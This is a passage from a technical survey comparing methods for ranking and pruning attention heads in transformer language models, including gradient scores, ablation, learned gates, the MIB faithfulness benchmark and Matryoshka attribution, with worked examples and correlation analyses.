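Michel and colleagues drew the best-known curves of this kind. They removed heads from their translation model and from BERT in steps of 10%, in order of gradient score and without retraining. They could remove about 20% of the translation heads and 40% of BERT's heads without noticeably hurting performance, but removing more made it drop sharply. The limit also varied by task, with BERT able to lose up to 50% of its heads when judging whether sentences are grammatical or are paraphrases of each other, and up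 to 60% when classifying movie reviews.

They also removed heads in order of their single-head ablation effects, but the gradient order gave better results. This is surprising because the gradient only estimates the ablation effect. The ablation order also had an advantage, because the researchers had measured the effects on the same data they used for the curves.

One likely reason is that the measured effect of removing a single head is exact only for the first removal. Once dozens of heads are gone, removing the next one may have a very different effect, and an exact measurement in the full model won't necessarily predict it better than an estimate does. The ablation effects were also measured as changes in BLEU or accuracy, and most were too small to distinguish from noise, so much of the ablation ranking may have been close to random. The gradient score used the loss, which responds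 to much smaller changes.

The two orders also treat harmful heads differently. The ablation order removes a head first if the metric rises without it, while the gradient score takes absolute values and so tends to keep any head with a large influence. Molchanov and colleagues had found the same advantage for absolute values in an image classifier. Li and colleagues also describe the gradient method as recomputing the scores after every few removals, so a head's score would reflect the loss of its duplicate. Michel and colleagues did not test which of these differences mattered.

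Other experiments in the study removed heads from one part of the model at a time. In most layers, one well-chosen head was enough when the rest of the model was intact. The clearest exception was the last layer of encoder-decoder attention, which lets the translation model use the source sentence as it generates the translation. Keeping only the best head there lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU. Pruning more than 60% of all encoder-decoder heads also ruined the translations, while removing 80% of the heads from either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention still left a score of around 30 BLEU.

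Michel and colleagues also repeated the pruning test on a smaller German-to-English model after each pass through its training data. After the first two passes, performance fell roughly in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads seemed about equally important. From the tenth pass on, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85 to 90% of its score.

### Learned gates against gradients and ablation

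McCarley (2019), in *Pruning a BERT-based Question Answering Model*, compared four ways to decide which heads to keep in a model that finds the answer to a question in a passage or recognizes that the passage does not contain one. The four methods were random selection, the gradient score of Michel and colleagues, the effect of removing each head alone, and hard concrete gates trained for one pass through the data with all other weights frozen.

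Random selection did worst. The gradient and single-head ablation curves were "substantially similar", so the advantage of gradients in the earlier study did not carry over to this task. The learned gates did best. Using them to remove half of the model's heads lowered its F1 score by 5 points from 75.0. F1 here measures the overlap between the model's answers and the right ones.

McCarley then trained gates on a larger model. Removing 44.3% of its heads lowered F1 only from 84.6 to 84.2 and cut the time needed to answer the test questions by about 14%. The remaining heads were mostly in the middle layers.

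Li and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2021 with differentiable subset pruning, their method for keeping a chosen number of heads, K. To soften the selection, the method applies a softmax to the heads' noisy scores K times. Each softmax gives every head a share, g, and the method adds log(1 − g) to the head's score before the next one. A head's gate is the sum of its shares.

For example, if three heads have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the noise is added, K = 2, and the temperature is 0.5, the first softmax gives shares of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The first head's large share lowers its score so much that the second softmax gives 0.13, 0.75 and 0.13. The gates are then 0.99, 0.87 and 0.14, which is close to selecting the first two heads.

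For a fair comparison with the gradient score, Li and colleagues froze the weights of a trained model and learned only the head scores, using the same number of gradient computations. These were the results with 24 heads left:

| Model | Learned scores | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT on MNLI (144 heads), accuracy | above 70% | below 50% |
| German-to-English translation (72 heads), BLEU | above 20 | about 0 |

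Learned scores have a built-in advantage on this test because they are trained while most of the other heads are missing, the same condition under which the test measures performance. The gradient score is first computed on the full model and, at best, updated as heads are removed. Hao and colleagues' method, which also uses weakened versions of the model, had a similar advantage over the first-order score when few heads were left.

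When Li and colleagues let the weights train along with the gates, the learned methods gave more similar results. Their method did about as well as the L0 gates of Voita and colleagues, and as a straight-through version of itself, until fewer than a sixth of the heads remained, when it did better than both. BERT lost 5.5 percentage points of accuracy with 12 heads left, and the translation model lost 4.22 BLEU with only 4. To compare the methods at equal sizes, the researchers had to add a few heads to the L0 results or remove a few.

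### Random pruning and retraining

A pruning curve needs a random baseline, because a model with many redundant heads will survive the loss of some heads however one chooses them. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, found that this baseline can be very strong if the model trains again after pruning. They removed random heads from BERT and from two translation models, each with 144 heads, and then continued training. BERT's average accuracy on four language tasks was:

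| Heads removed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.9% |
| 50% | 89.0% |
| 70% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 82.9% |

Half of BERT's heads could therefore be removed at random with a loss of less than one point of accuracy. The translation models lost at most 0.15 BLEU with 60% of their heads removed and less than 1 BLEU with 75% removed.

Next, they tested whether it helps to spare heads in supposedly important positions. Earlier work by Voita and colleagues had pointed to the lower layers for attention within the encoder or decoder, and to the higher layers for attention between them. Budhraja and colleagues kept more heads in those positions in one set of models and fewer in another. These are the scores for English-to-Russian translation, where the full model scored 29.09:

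| Heads removed | Important positions mostly kept | Important positions mostly pruned |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.62 | 29.43 |
| 40% | 29.17 | 29.57 |
| 50% | 29.01 | 29.35 |
| 60% | 28.99 | 28.78 |
| 75% | 28.48 | 28.35 |

Neither approach was consistently better. The largest gap was 0.40 BLEU, and scores typically varied by about 0.2 BLEU between random selections of heads.

In BERT, pruning whole layers at the top did about as much damage as pruning the same number at the bottom. Removing middle layers did more damage than removing the same number from the two ends in 14 of 16 comparisons. For instance, accuracy on movie reviews was 87.8% without the middle six layers and 92.3% without the top three and bottom three. Li and colleagues' method and McCarley's gates also kept mostly middle layers in BERT.

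Budhraja and colleagues conclude that a head's importance does not strongly predict whether it can be pruned. But they chose heads by position rather than ranking them individually by ablation, gradients or learned gates. Two heads in the same layer can have very different scores, so the results provide little evidence about those methods.

Retraining also makes the test much weaker, because the curve then shows how well the remaining network can learn the task again rather than how well the kept heads work as they are. This can hide much of the damage. After McCarley's larger model lost 52.6% of its heads and 65.2% of its feed-forward neurons, its F1 was 80.9, but one more pass through the training data raised it to 83.2, recovering well over half of the loss.

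The contrast on MNLI is even larger. When Li and colleagues kept only the 24 heads with the best gradient scores and froze the weights, BERT scored below 50%. When Budhraja and colleagues removed 90% of the heads at random, leaving about 14, and retrained the model, it scored 75.1%. The two studies used different validation sets for MNLI, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points. An engineer who plans to retrain may not need a good ranking, but a test of the ranking itself should keep the weights frozen.

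### A standard faithfulness curve

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has provided a standard test with frozen weights since 2025. It covers 12 model-task pairs, using four models (from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B) and tasks such as IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. A method ranks the model's components, and the benchmark keeps the top-ranked fraction, at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100%. It replaces the outputs of all other components with their outputs on a matched prompt that has a different answer, as in counterfactual ablation.

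The vertical axis of the curve is faithfulness. If m(k) is the logit difference with the top k components kept, then

faithfulness = [m(k) − m(0)] / [m(all) − m(0)].

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the intact model and −3 when every component's output is replaced with its output on the matched prompt. A set of components that brings the difference to 0 has a faithfulness of 0.5, and a set that brings it to 3 has a faithfulness of 1. A set that brings it to 9 has a faithfulness of 2, because it favors the right answer more strongly than the intact model does.

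The benchmark summarizes the curve with two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, where higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a line at 1, where 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding components that help the model do the task and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including behavior that may be unwanted.

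The four-head example shows how these aims conflict. Dividing f by 6 gives the faithfulness, and measuring the areas with straight lines between the five possible sizes gives:

| Order in which heads join | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| A, C, D, B | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| C, D, A, B | 0.58 | 0.42 |

CPR is highest when the harmful head D is added last, but CMD is lowest when D is added before the duplicate head B, because the intact model's performance includes the harm that D does.

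*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* argues that, in practice, CMD can penalize a method for correctly identifying a harmful component. The method may give that component a large absolute score, so the component is added early and pulls the curve far below 1. The last order in the table, which ranks heads by absolute gradient, has this problem. The 2025 paper therefore reports CMD only in an appendix.

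Arora and colleagues point out that CPR has its own weaknesses. Since the logit difference has no upper limit, very high faithfulness at one size can make up for poor faithfulness at another. The ten sizes are also unevenly spaced, and the area depends mostly on the large ones. The point where half of the components remain accounts for 40% of the weight, while all the sizes up to 5% together account for less than 8%. The full model always has a faithfulness of 1 and contributes 0.25, so even a random order scores about 0.25, compared with about 1 for a set of components that exactly matched the intact model at every size.

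### Matryoshka attribution

Subset pruning learns scores for one chosen number of heads, so a different number needs a new training run. In 2026, Arora and colleagues removed this limitation with Matryoshka attribution, named after the Russian dolls that fit inside each other. It learns a single order for all sizes by changing the number of components at every training step:

1. Draw a budget k at random, with every number from 1 to one less than the total equally likely.
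2. Add the same constant to every component's score and put each result through a sigmoid. Choose the constant so that the resulting gates sum to k.
3. Run the model with each component's output blended with its output on a matched prompt, in proportion to its gate.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model favors the original answer more strongly. The model's weights stay frozen.

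All scores start at 0. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the gates for two different budgets are:

| Score | Gate for k = 1 | Gate for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.45 |

A larger budget opens every gate further but never changes their order. After training, the researchers discard these soft gates, sort the components by score and keep the top k at full strength. The method needs no penalty on open gates, because the budget already fixes their sum.

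At the first step, all gates have the same value, as they do at each point on the integrated gradients path. Arora and colleagues prove that, with ordinary gradient descent, the average first update is a weighted version of integrated gradients, shifted by a constant that does not change the ranking. Later updates differ because the gates of high-scoring components are already more open than the rest. When the gates were not learned, the average CPR on the benchmark for heads and feed-forward blocks fell from 2.06 to 1.33, close to the 1.30 of integrated gradients.

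Requiring a single order could in theory be a serious restriction, because the best small set of components may not be contained in the best large one. Arora and colleagues also trained hard concrete gates separately for several set sizes. On average, 90% of the components in a smaller set were also in the larger ones, so using a single order loses little on these tasks.

### Scores for connections and for heads

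Matryoshka attribution leads the official MIB ranking with an average CPR of 5.6 on a secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. But this entry ranks connections between components, not heads. A single head sends its output to many later components, so a method that ranks connections can keep the helpful ones and cut the harmful ones, while a head-level ranking has to keep or drop all of a head's connections together.

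A score of 5.6 means that faithfulness averaged 5.6 across sizes. The reduced models therefore favored the right answer far more strongly than the intact ones did, instead of reproducing their preference closely. Arora and colleagues trained the scores to maximize the logit difference, which is also what CPR measures. The result is excellent evidence that the method finds connections that promote the right answer, but much weaker evidence that those connections explain how strongly the intact model prefers it.

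In a separate test, the method ranked whole attention heads, feed-forward blocks and the model's input. Its average CPR on the public test set was 2.06, which beat single-component ablation by 0.92 and integrated gradients by 0.77. It outscored both on all 12 pairs of model and task. The gap between the method and hard concrete gates trained separately for each size was only 0.21, but the gates took about 50 times as much computation.

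Because of the weaknesses of CPR, Arora and colleagues also introduced a measure called compactness. It counts how often the right answer stays ahead of the alternative, regardless of the margin, and spaces the sizes on a logarithmic scale so that small sets matter more. On the validation data, the averages for heads and blocks were:

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |
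| Hard concrete gates, one setting | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Single-component ablation | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| First-order score | 0.46 | 0.15 |

Matryoshka attribution is barely ahead of integrated gradients on compactness. The two methods are about equally good at finding small sets of heads that still give the right answer, so the large difference in CPR comes mainly from larger sets and wider margins. Drawing small budgets more often during training raised Matryoshka attribution's compactness to 0.50 but lowered its CPR to 1.85, so the choice of training budgets depends on what the ranking is for.

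The results were fairly stable between training runs. The average CPR had a standard deviation of 0.04 over three random seeds, although the standard deviation was 0.43 on the hardest set of multiple-choice questions. Runs with similar scores could still rank the heads differently.

The benchmark also does not test attention heads separately from feed-forward blocks. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 blocks, but losing a block can do much more damage than losing a head. The methods in this comparison differed mainly in where they ranked the blocks, so a higher score may come from placing a few blocks correctly rather than ranking the heads better.

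## How far the rankings agree

Two methods can rank the same heads differently even when neither makes an error. In the four-head example, every score follows exactly from the formula, yet the methods produce several different orders:

| Method | What it measures | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-head ablation | Loss from closing this gate alone | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 | C, A = B, D |
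| Signed first-order score | Slope with all gates open | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 | C, A = B, D |
| Absolute first-order score | Size of that slope | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | C, D, A = B |
| Restoring one head | Gain from opening this gate alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | −1 | A = B, C, D |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope as all gates open together | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | C, A = B, D |
| Shapley value | Average gain over all orders of joining | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | C, A = B, D |
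| Linear fit, 5% of heads removed | Average effect when few others are missing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | −1 | C, A = B, D |
| Gates, penalty on open heads | Highest penalty at which training keeps the head | 4 | 0 | 3 | −1 | A, C, B, D |
| Gates, penalty on closed heads | Highest penalty at which training removes the head | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | C, A = B, D |

Restoring one head means opening its gate while all the others stay closed. Researchers do something similar when they run a model on an altered prompt and put back one head's output from the original prompt. In the first row for gates, A and B could appear in either order. Causal Head Gating labels A and C as facilitating, B as irrelevant and D as interfering. This example has no values for attention entropy, confidence or output norm.

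Spearman's ρ between single-head ablation and the Shapley value is 1, although the two methods give the duplicates different scores. It is 0.63 between single-head ablation and the gates with a penalty on open heads. It is −0.78 between the absolute first-order score and restoring one head, so these two rankings are nearly opposite. The first-order score for A is computed with its duplicate active, whereas the restoration score is computed with the duplicate missing.

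In real models, estimation errors and sampling noise add to these differences. The comparison between a gradient estimate and the intervention it approximates is therefore the easiest to interpret, because both are meant to measure the same effect.

### Gradient estimates and measured effects

The most detailed evidence on attention heads comes from *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* by Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026). They gave language models sequences such as "cup cup cup tree cup cup cup", which should continue with "tree". To measure a head's effect, they took its average output on normal prompts, substituted that for its output on prompts with a scrambled pattern, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. They then estimated the same effects with attribution patching.

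In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150. The Pearson correlation between their scores was 0.983, but the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, was 0.60.

Such a gap between Pearson's and Spearman's correlations is common when a few heads have much larger effects than the rest. Suppose a model has 100 heads. One scores 10 by both methods, and the other 99 have small scores that are unrelated between the methods, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Pearson's correlation is then about 0.92, and Spearman's is about 0.03.

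The agreement in Llama extends beyond the top heads, however. If the methods had ranked the top 150 identically and the other 4,970 at random, ρ would have been only about 0.09. But a ρ of 0.60 still leaves plenty of disagreement about which heads to prune. If the two scores were normally distributed with that rank correlation, their bottom halves would have about 71% of their heads in common.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) also reports that attribution and activation patching pick out largely the same top heads. It studies an image-and-text model and scores each head by its influence on the model's internal features for spatial relations such as "on top of".

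Attribution patching is not reliable in every model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tests it on two models that control robots, scoring layers instead of heads. The rank correlation with activation patching was 0.972 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.097 in π0.5, where it was not statistically significant. Replacing a whole layer's output is usually a larger change than replacing one head's, so attribution patching's linear estimate may be less accurate for layers.

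The accuracy of attribution patching can also vary between models on the same task. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) predicts that the estimates will be worst when the second-order term of the Taylor expansion is large. It predicts large errors for Pythia-410M and small ones for GPT-2 on the IOI task, and intermediate errors for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall. The paper proposes a second-order correction, whose simplest form takes two backward passes per head and prompt instead of one.

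That paper judges the estimates by their average error on the five components with the largest measured effects, divided by the range of all measured effects. This can reveal errors that a rank correlation misses. Suppose the five largest effects are 2, 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the lowest effect in the model is −0.4, and every estimate is half the measured effect. The ranking is perfect, but the average error is 0.48, or 20% of the range.

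Maka and colleagues forced a head in a translation model to put 99% of its attention on a chosen token and recorded the change in accuracy. Besides ordinary correlations, they computed normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which emphasizes the top of the list by giving a useful head less credit the lower it ranks. In its usual form, a useful head counts 1 at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.25 at rank 15. Ranking heads by the gradient of their max-margin loss gave the highest NDCG in most settings.

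They expect gradients to predict improvements better than declines. Attention weights sum to 1, so raising one weight lowers others, and accuracy may fall because the head attends less to another important token. The gradient for the chosen token does not show which token that is.

### Direct contributions and total effects

A low correlation is less surprising when two scores measure different effects. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which rate a language model's answers. Its evaluation compared the direct contribution to the rating with the effect of patching for 64 components, the attention layer and the feed-forward block in each of 32 layers.

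In one of the models, late feed-forward blocks made the largest direct contributions to the helpfulness rating but had almost no patching effect. Early components had the largest patching effects but unremarkable direct contributions. This fits the earlier finding that early layers affect the output mostly through later ones.

The table puts one result from this evaluation, for a reward model called ArmoRM, beside the results for attribution patching:

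| Scores compared | Model | Units | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution and activation patching | Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 heads | 0.983 | 0.60 |
| Attribution and activation patching | GR00T N1.7 | Layers | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| Attribution and activation patching | π0.5 | Layers | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| Direct contribution and patching | ArmoRM, correctness | 64 attention layers and feed-forward blocks | 0.42 | 0.125 |

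In the last row, Pearson's correlation is statistically significant and Spearman's is not. The library's documentation attributes such differences to single extreme components. Each of these comparisons used only one pair of answers, so other answers could give different results.

### Heads and feed-forward blocks in one ranking

Arora and colleagues compared rankings from many methods on the MIB benchmark, averaging Spearman's ρ over its tasks. The rankings from Matryoshka attribution were similar to those from single-component interventions, other learned masks, and two gradient methods, expected gradients and AttnLRP. Expected gradients is a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path, and AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers.

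The weaker gradient methods' rankings clearly differed from Matryoshka attribution's for the feed-forward blocks, but not for the attention heads. So the low CPR of input-times-gradient, the first-order score, seems to come mostly from how it ranks the feed-forward blocks.

Pooling heads and blocks can make a correlation overstate or understate how far two methods agree about the heads. Suppose both methods place GPT-2 small's 12 blocks above its 144 heads, but otherwise order the blocks and the heads at random. The pooled ρ is about 0.21. If both methods instead order the heads identically and the blocks identically, but one places all the blocks above the heads and the other places them all below, the pooled ρ is only 0.57.

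Li and Janson's comparison of ablation types also pooled heads with blocks, so the same caution applies. Researchers interested in heads should compute the correlation for heads alone, and preferably within layers too, because Molchanov and colleagues found much better agreement within layers than across the network.

### Two disputed heads in the IOI circuit

Arora and colleagues also checked how the methods rank the components of the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The methods largely agreed, except that input-times-gradient treated feed-forward blocks differently. Two heads stand out, however.

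The rankings differ widely on head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero), one of the three name movers. Matryoshka attribution, AttnLRP and the other learned masks give it a high score, while integrated gradients, expected gradients and single-component interventions rank it among the lowest.

Redundancy could explain part of this. Other heads can supply the name when head 9.6 is missing, so intervening on 9.6 alone may have little effect. A learned mask tests it while many of the other heads are missing too. For the same reason, head A scores 0 by ablation and 4 by learned gates. But integrated gradients also weakens the other heads, and it gives A a score of 2, so redundancy alone should not put 9.6 near the bottom of that ranking. If the scores keep their signs, a head near the bottom would seem to do harm, which is a stronger disagreement than a score near zero.

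The other is head 11.2, a backup name mover. It is part of the published circuit, but all the methods rank it low. Both results can be correct, because the original study identified the backup heads only after removing the main name movers, while the methods score heads in the intact model. The agreement among methods is therefore weak evidence against the published circuit.

### Exact interventions that disagree

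Direct measurements can also produce very different rankings. Arora and colleagues tested both counterfactual ablation and restoring a component's original output.

On the benchmark's test set, Matryoshka attribution scored 1.78 CPR points higher than restoration and 1.79 higher than a random order. Restoration therefore did no better than chance, while counterfactual ablation did much better.

This makes sense if the tasks need several components at once. In the earlier example of one head that finds a name and another that copies it, ablation gives each head a score of 3, but restoring either alone gains nothing. For the duplicates A and B, ablating either alone loses nothing, but restoring either alone produces a gain.

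Two methods that perform alike with one replacement can also perform differently with another. With outputs from a matched prompt as the replacement, AttnLRP and expected gradients had almost the same average CPR on the validation data, 1.32 and 1.31. When Arora and colleagues repeated the training and testing with zeros instead, AttnLRP did much better than expected gradients.

Arora and colleagues found that the more strongly two tasks' scores correlated on Llama 3.1 8B, the better one task's ranking worked on the other. Heads 15.13 and 16.21 ranked near the top on three of the arithmetic tasks.

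### Ablation and the local learning coefficient

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) compares ablation with a score based on a head's weights instead of its output. The score is a refined version of the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains a model's weights. The coefficient is low when the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss. The refined version varies only one head's weights and holds all the others fixed.

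To estimate the coefficient, they repeatedly make small random changes to the head's weights, favoring changes that keep the loss low, and average the rise in loss. They then multiply that average by a constant, which was 30 in their experiments, so an average rise of 0.2 gives a coefficient of 6. They describe this as a kind of ablation that makes typical small changes to the weights instead of removing an output.

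The model had two layers of eight heads and no feed-forward blocks. At the end of training, resample ablation ranked the heads in an order "very close" to their order by the coefficient. Both rankings were also similar to the ranking by Hessian trace, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each of a head's weights. The researchers judged these similarities from charts and did not report a correlation. With only 16 heads, two unrelated rankings would have a rank correlation (ρ) above 0.5 about 2.5% of the time.

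The match is interesting because the coefficient measures complexity, not importance. Heads that had memorized many word sequences had high values, while those that followed simple rules, such as the induction heads, had low ones. So a simple but important head could rank low by the coefficient and high by ablation.

Ablation and the coefficient also differed during training. Ablation made the first head in layer 0 look unusual for much of training, whereas the coefficient grouped it with the heads it eventually resembled. One of the two induction heads was easier to distinguish with the coefficient than with ablation. Zero, mean and resample ablation mostly produced curves with the same shape, and Wang and colleagues considered the practical differences small enough to use mean ablation by default.

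### Scores read from a head's output

Pinier and colleagues also computed two scores that require no intervention. The brain score measures how closely the similarities between a head's outputs for eight patterns match the similarities between recordings of human brain activity for the same patterns. The concept score measures whether a head produces similar outputs for the same pattern when the words, symbols or answer format change.

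The brain score had almost no rank correlation with the patching score. In Llama-3.1-70B, ρ was 0.03, and across 17 models it ranged from −0.017 to 0.077. The researchers then set heads to zero in order of each score, starting with the highest, and compared the fall in accuracy with that from removing the same number of random heads. These are the largest differences, averaged over the models:

| Heads removed in order of | Extra fall in accuracy | Share of heads removed at that point |
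|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Removing the heads with the highest brain scores did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. The top of a ranking can therefore contain useful information even when the correlation across all heads is near zero. The patching score was still far better. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the top 125 heads by patching score, or 2.4% of the total, reduced accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing.

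*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 0.37 between attention entropy and the quality of explanations for image classifiers. The quality measure adds or deletes parts of an image in the order given by a heatmap and records how the prediction changes. Heatmaps made from the most focused heads scored better than those made from all heads. This shows that focused heads help explain a prediction, but not that the classifier depends on them more.

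### How noise limits a correlation

Two noisy scores cannot agree perfectly, even if they measure the same thing. A score's reliability is its correlation with itself when a researcher computes it again on new data or with a new random seed. If the errors in two scores are independent, then

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

This formula is exact for Pearson's correlation and a good approximation for Spearman's. In Huang's experiment, the ablation scores from two halves of the data had a rank correlation of 0.974. If a researcher compared these scores with gate scores that correlate at only 0.5 between training runs, the highest correlation to expect would be √(0.974 × 0.5), or about 0.70. A measured value of 0.60 would then imply a true correlation of about 0.86, so most of the apparent disagreement would come from noise in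 the gate scores.

Using the same examples for both scores can make the rankings agree more than they otherwise would. A few unusual prompts may raise both a head's ablation score and its gradient score, even though the head may not matter on other prompts. Computing the two scores on separate data avoids this problem.

Gates that end up fully open or closed also limit how high ρ can be, because many heads tie. If gates keep 34 of 144 heads, as in one of the IOI experiments, and these are exactly the 34 with the largest ablation effects, ρ is still only about 0.74. The share of heads that both methods select is a better measure in this case.

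Numerical details can make a score unreliable too. The lecture slides *Head-CRP* describe layer-wise relevance propagation on a vision transformer with 72 heads. The method divides by sums that can be close to zero, so programs add a small constant to the denominator. Relevance grew by a factor of about 2,700 in a single layer with a constant of 10⁻⁶, but by a factor of less than 1.4 with a constant of 0.1. According to the slides, the last layer also always dominates the list of top heads without normalization within layers.

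### Missing comparisons

*Head-CRP* defines eight scores for the same 72 heads, including single-head ablation, a Shapley estimate, integrated gradients and a score that multiplies attention weights by the length of the value vectors. It does not report how well the scores agree.

No one seems to have published a rank correlation between heads' Shapley values and their single-head ablation effects in language models. Held and Yang compared Shapley values with gradient scores only by pruning heads. The closest evidence comes from Bair and colleagues, who compared the top five heads from Lasso with the top five from single-head ablation. Noise could explain much of the difference between the two lists.

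Several other pairs also seem to lack a direct comparison for heads:

- optimal ablation with Shapley values or learned gates
- attention entropy, confidence or output norm with optimal ablation
- gates trained with frozen weights and gates trained together with the weights, scored on the same model
- the local learning coefficient with any ablation score in a model with feed-forward blocks

Comparing Shapley values with ablation would need little computing power in a small model. Huang's experiments on GPT-2 small included several rounds of ablating every head and took 199 seconds in total. One random order of the heads takes about as many runs as one such round, so 1,000 orders on the same amount of data would take at most about 55 hours.
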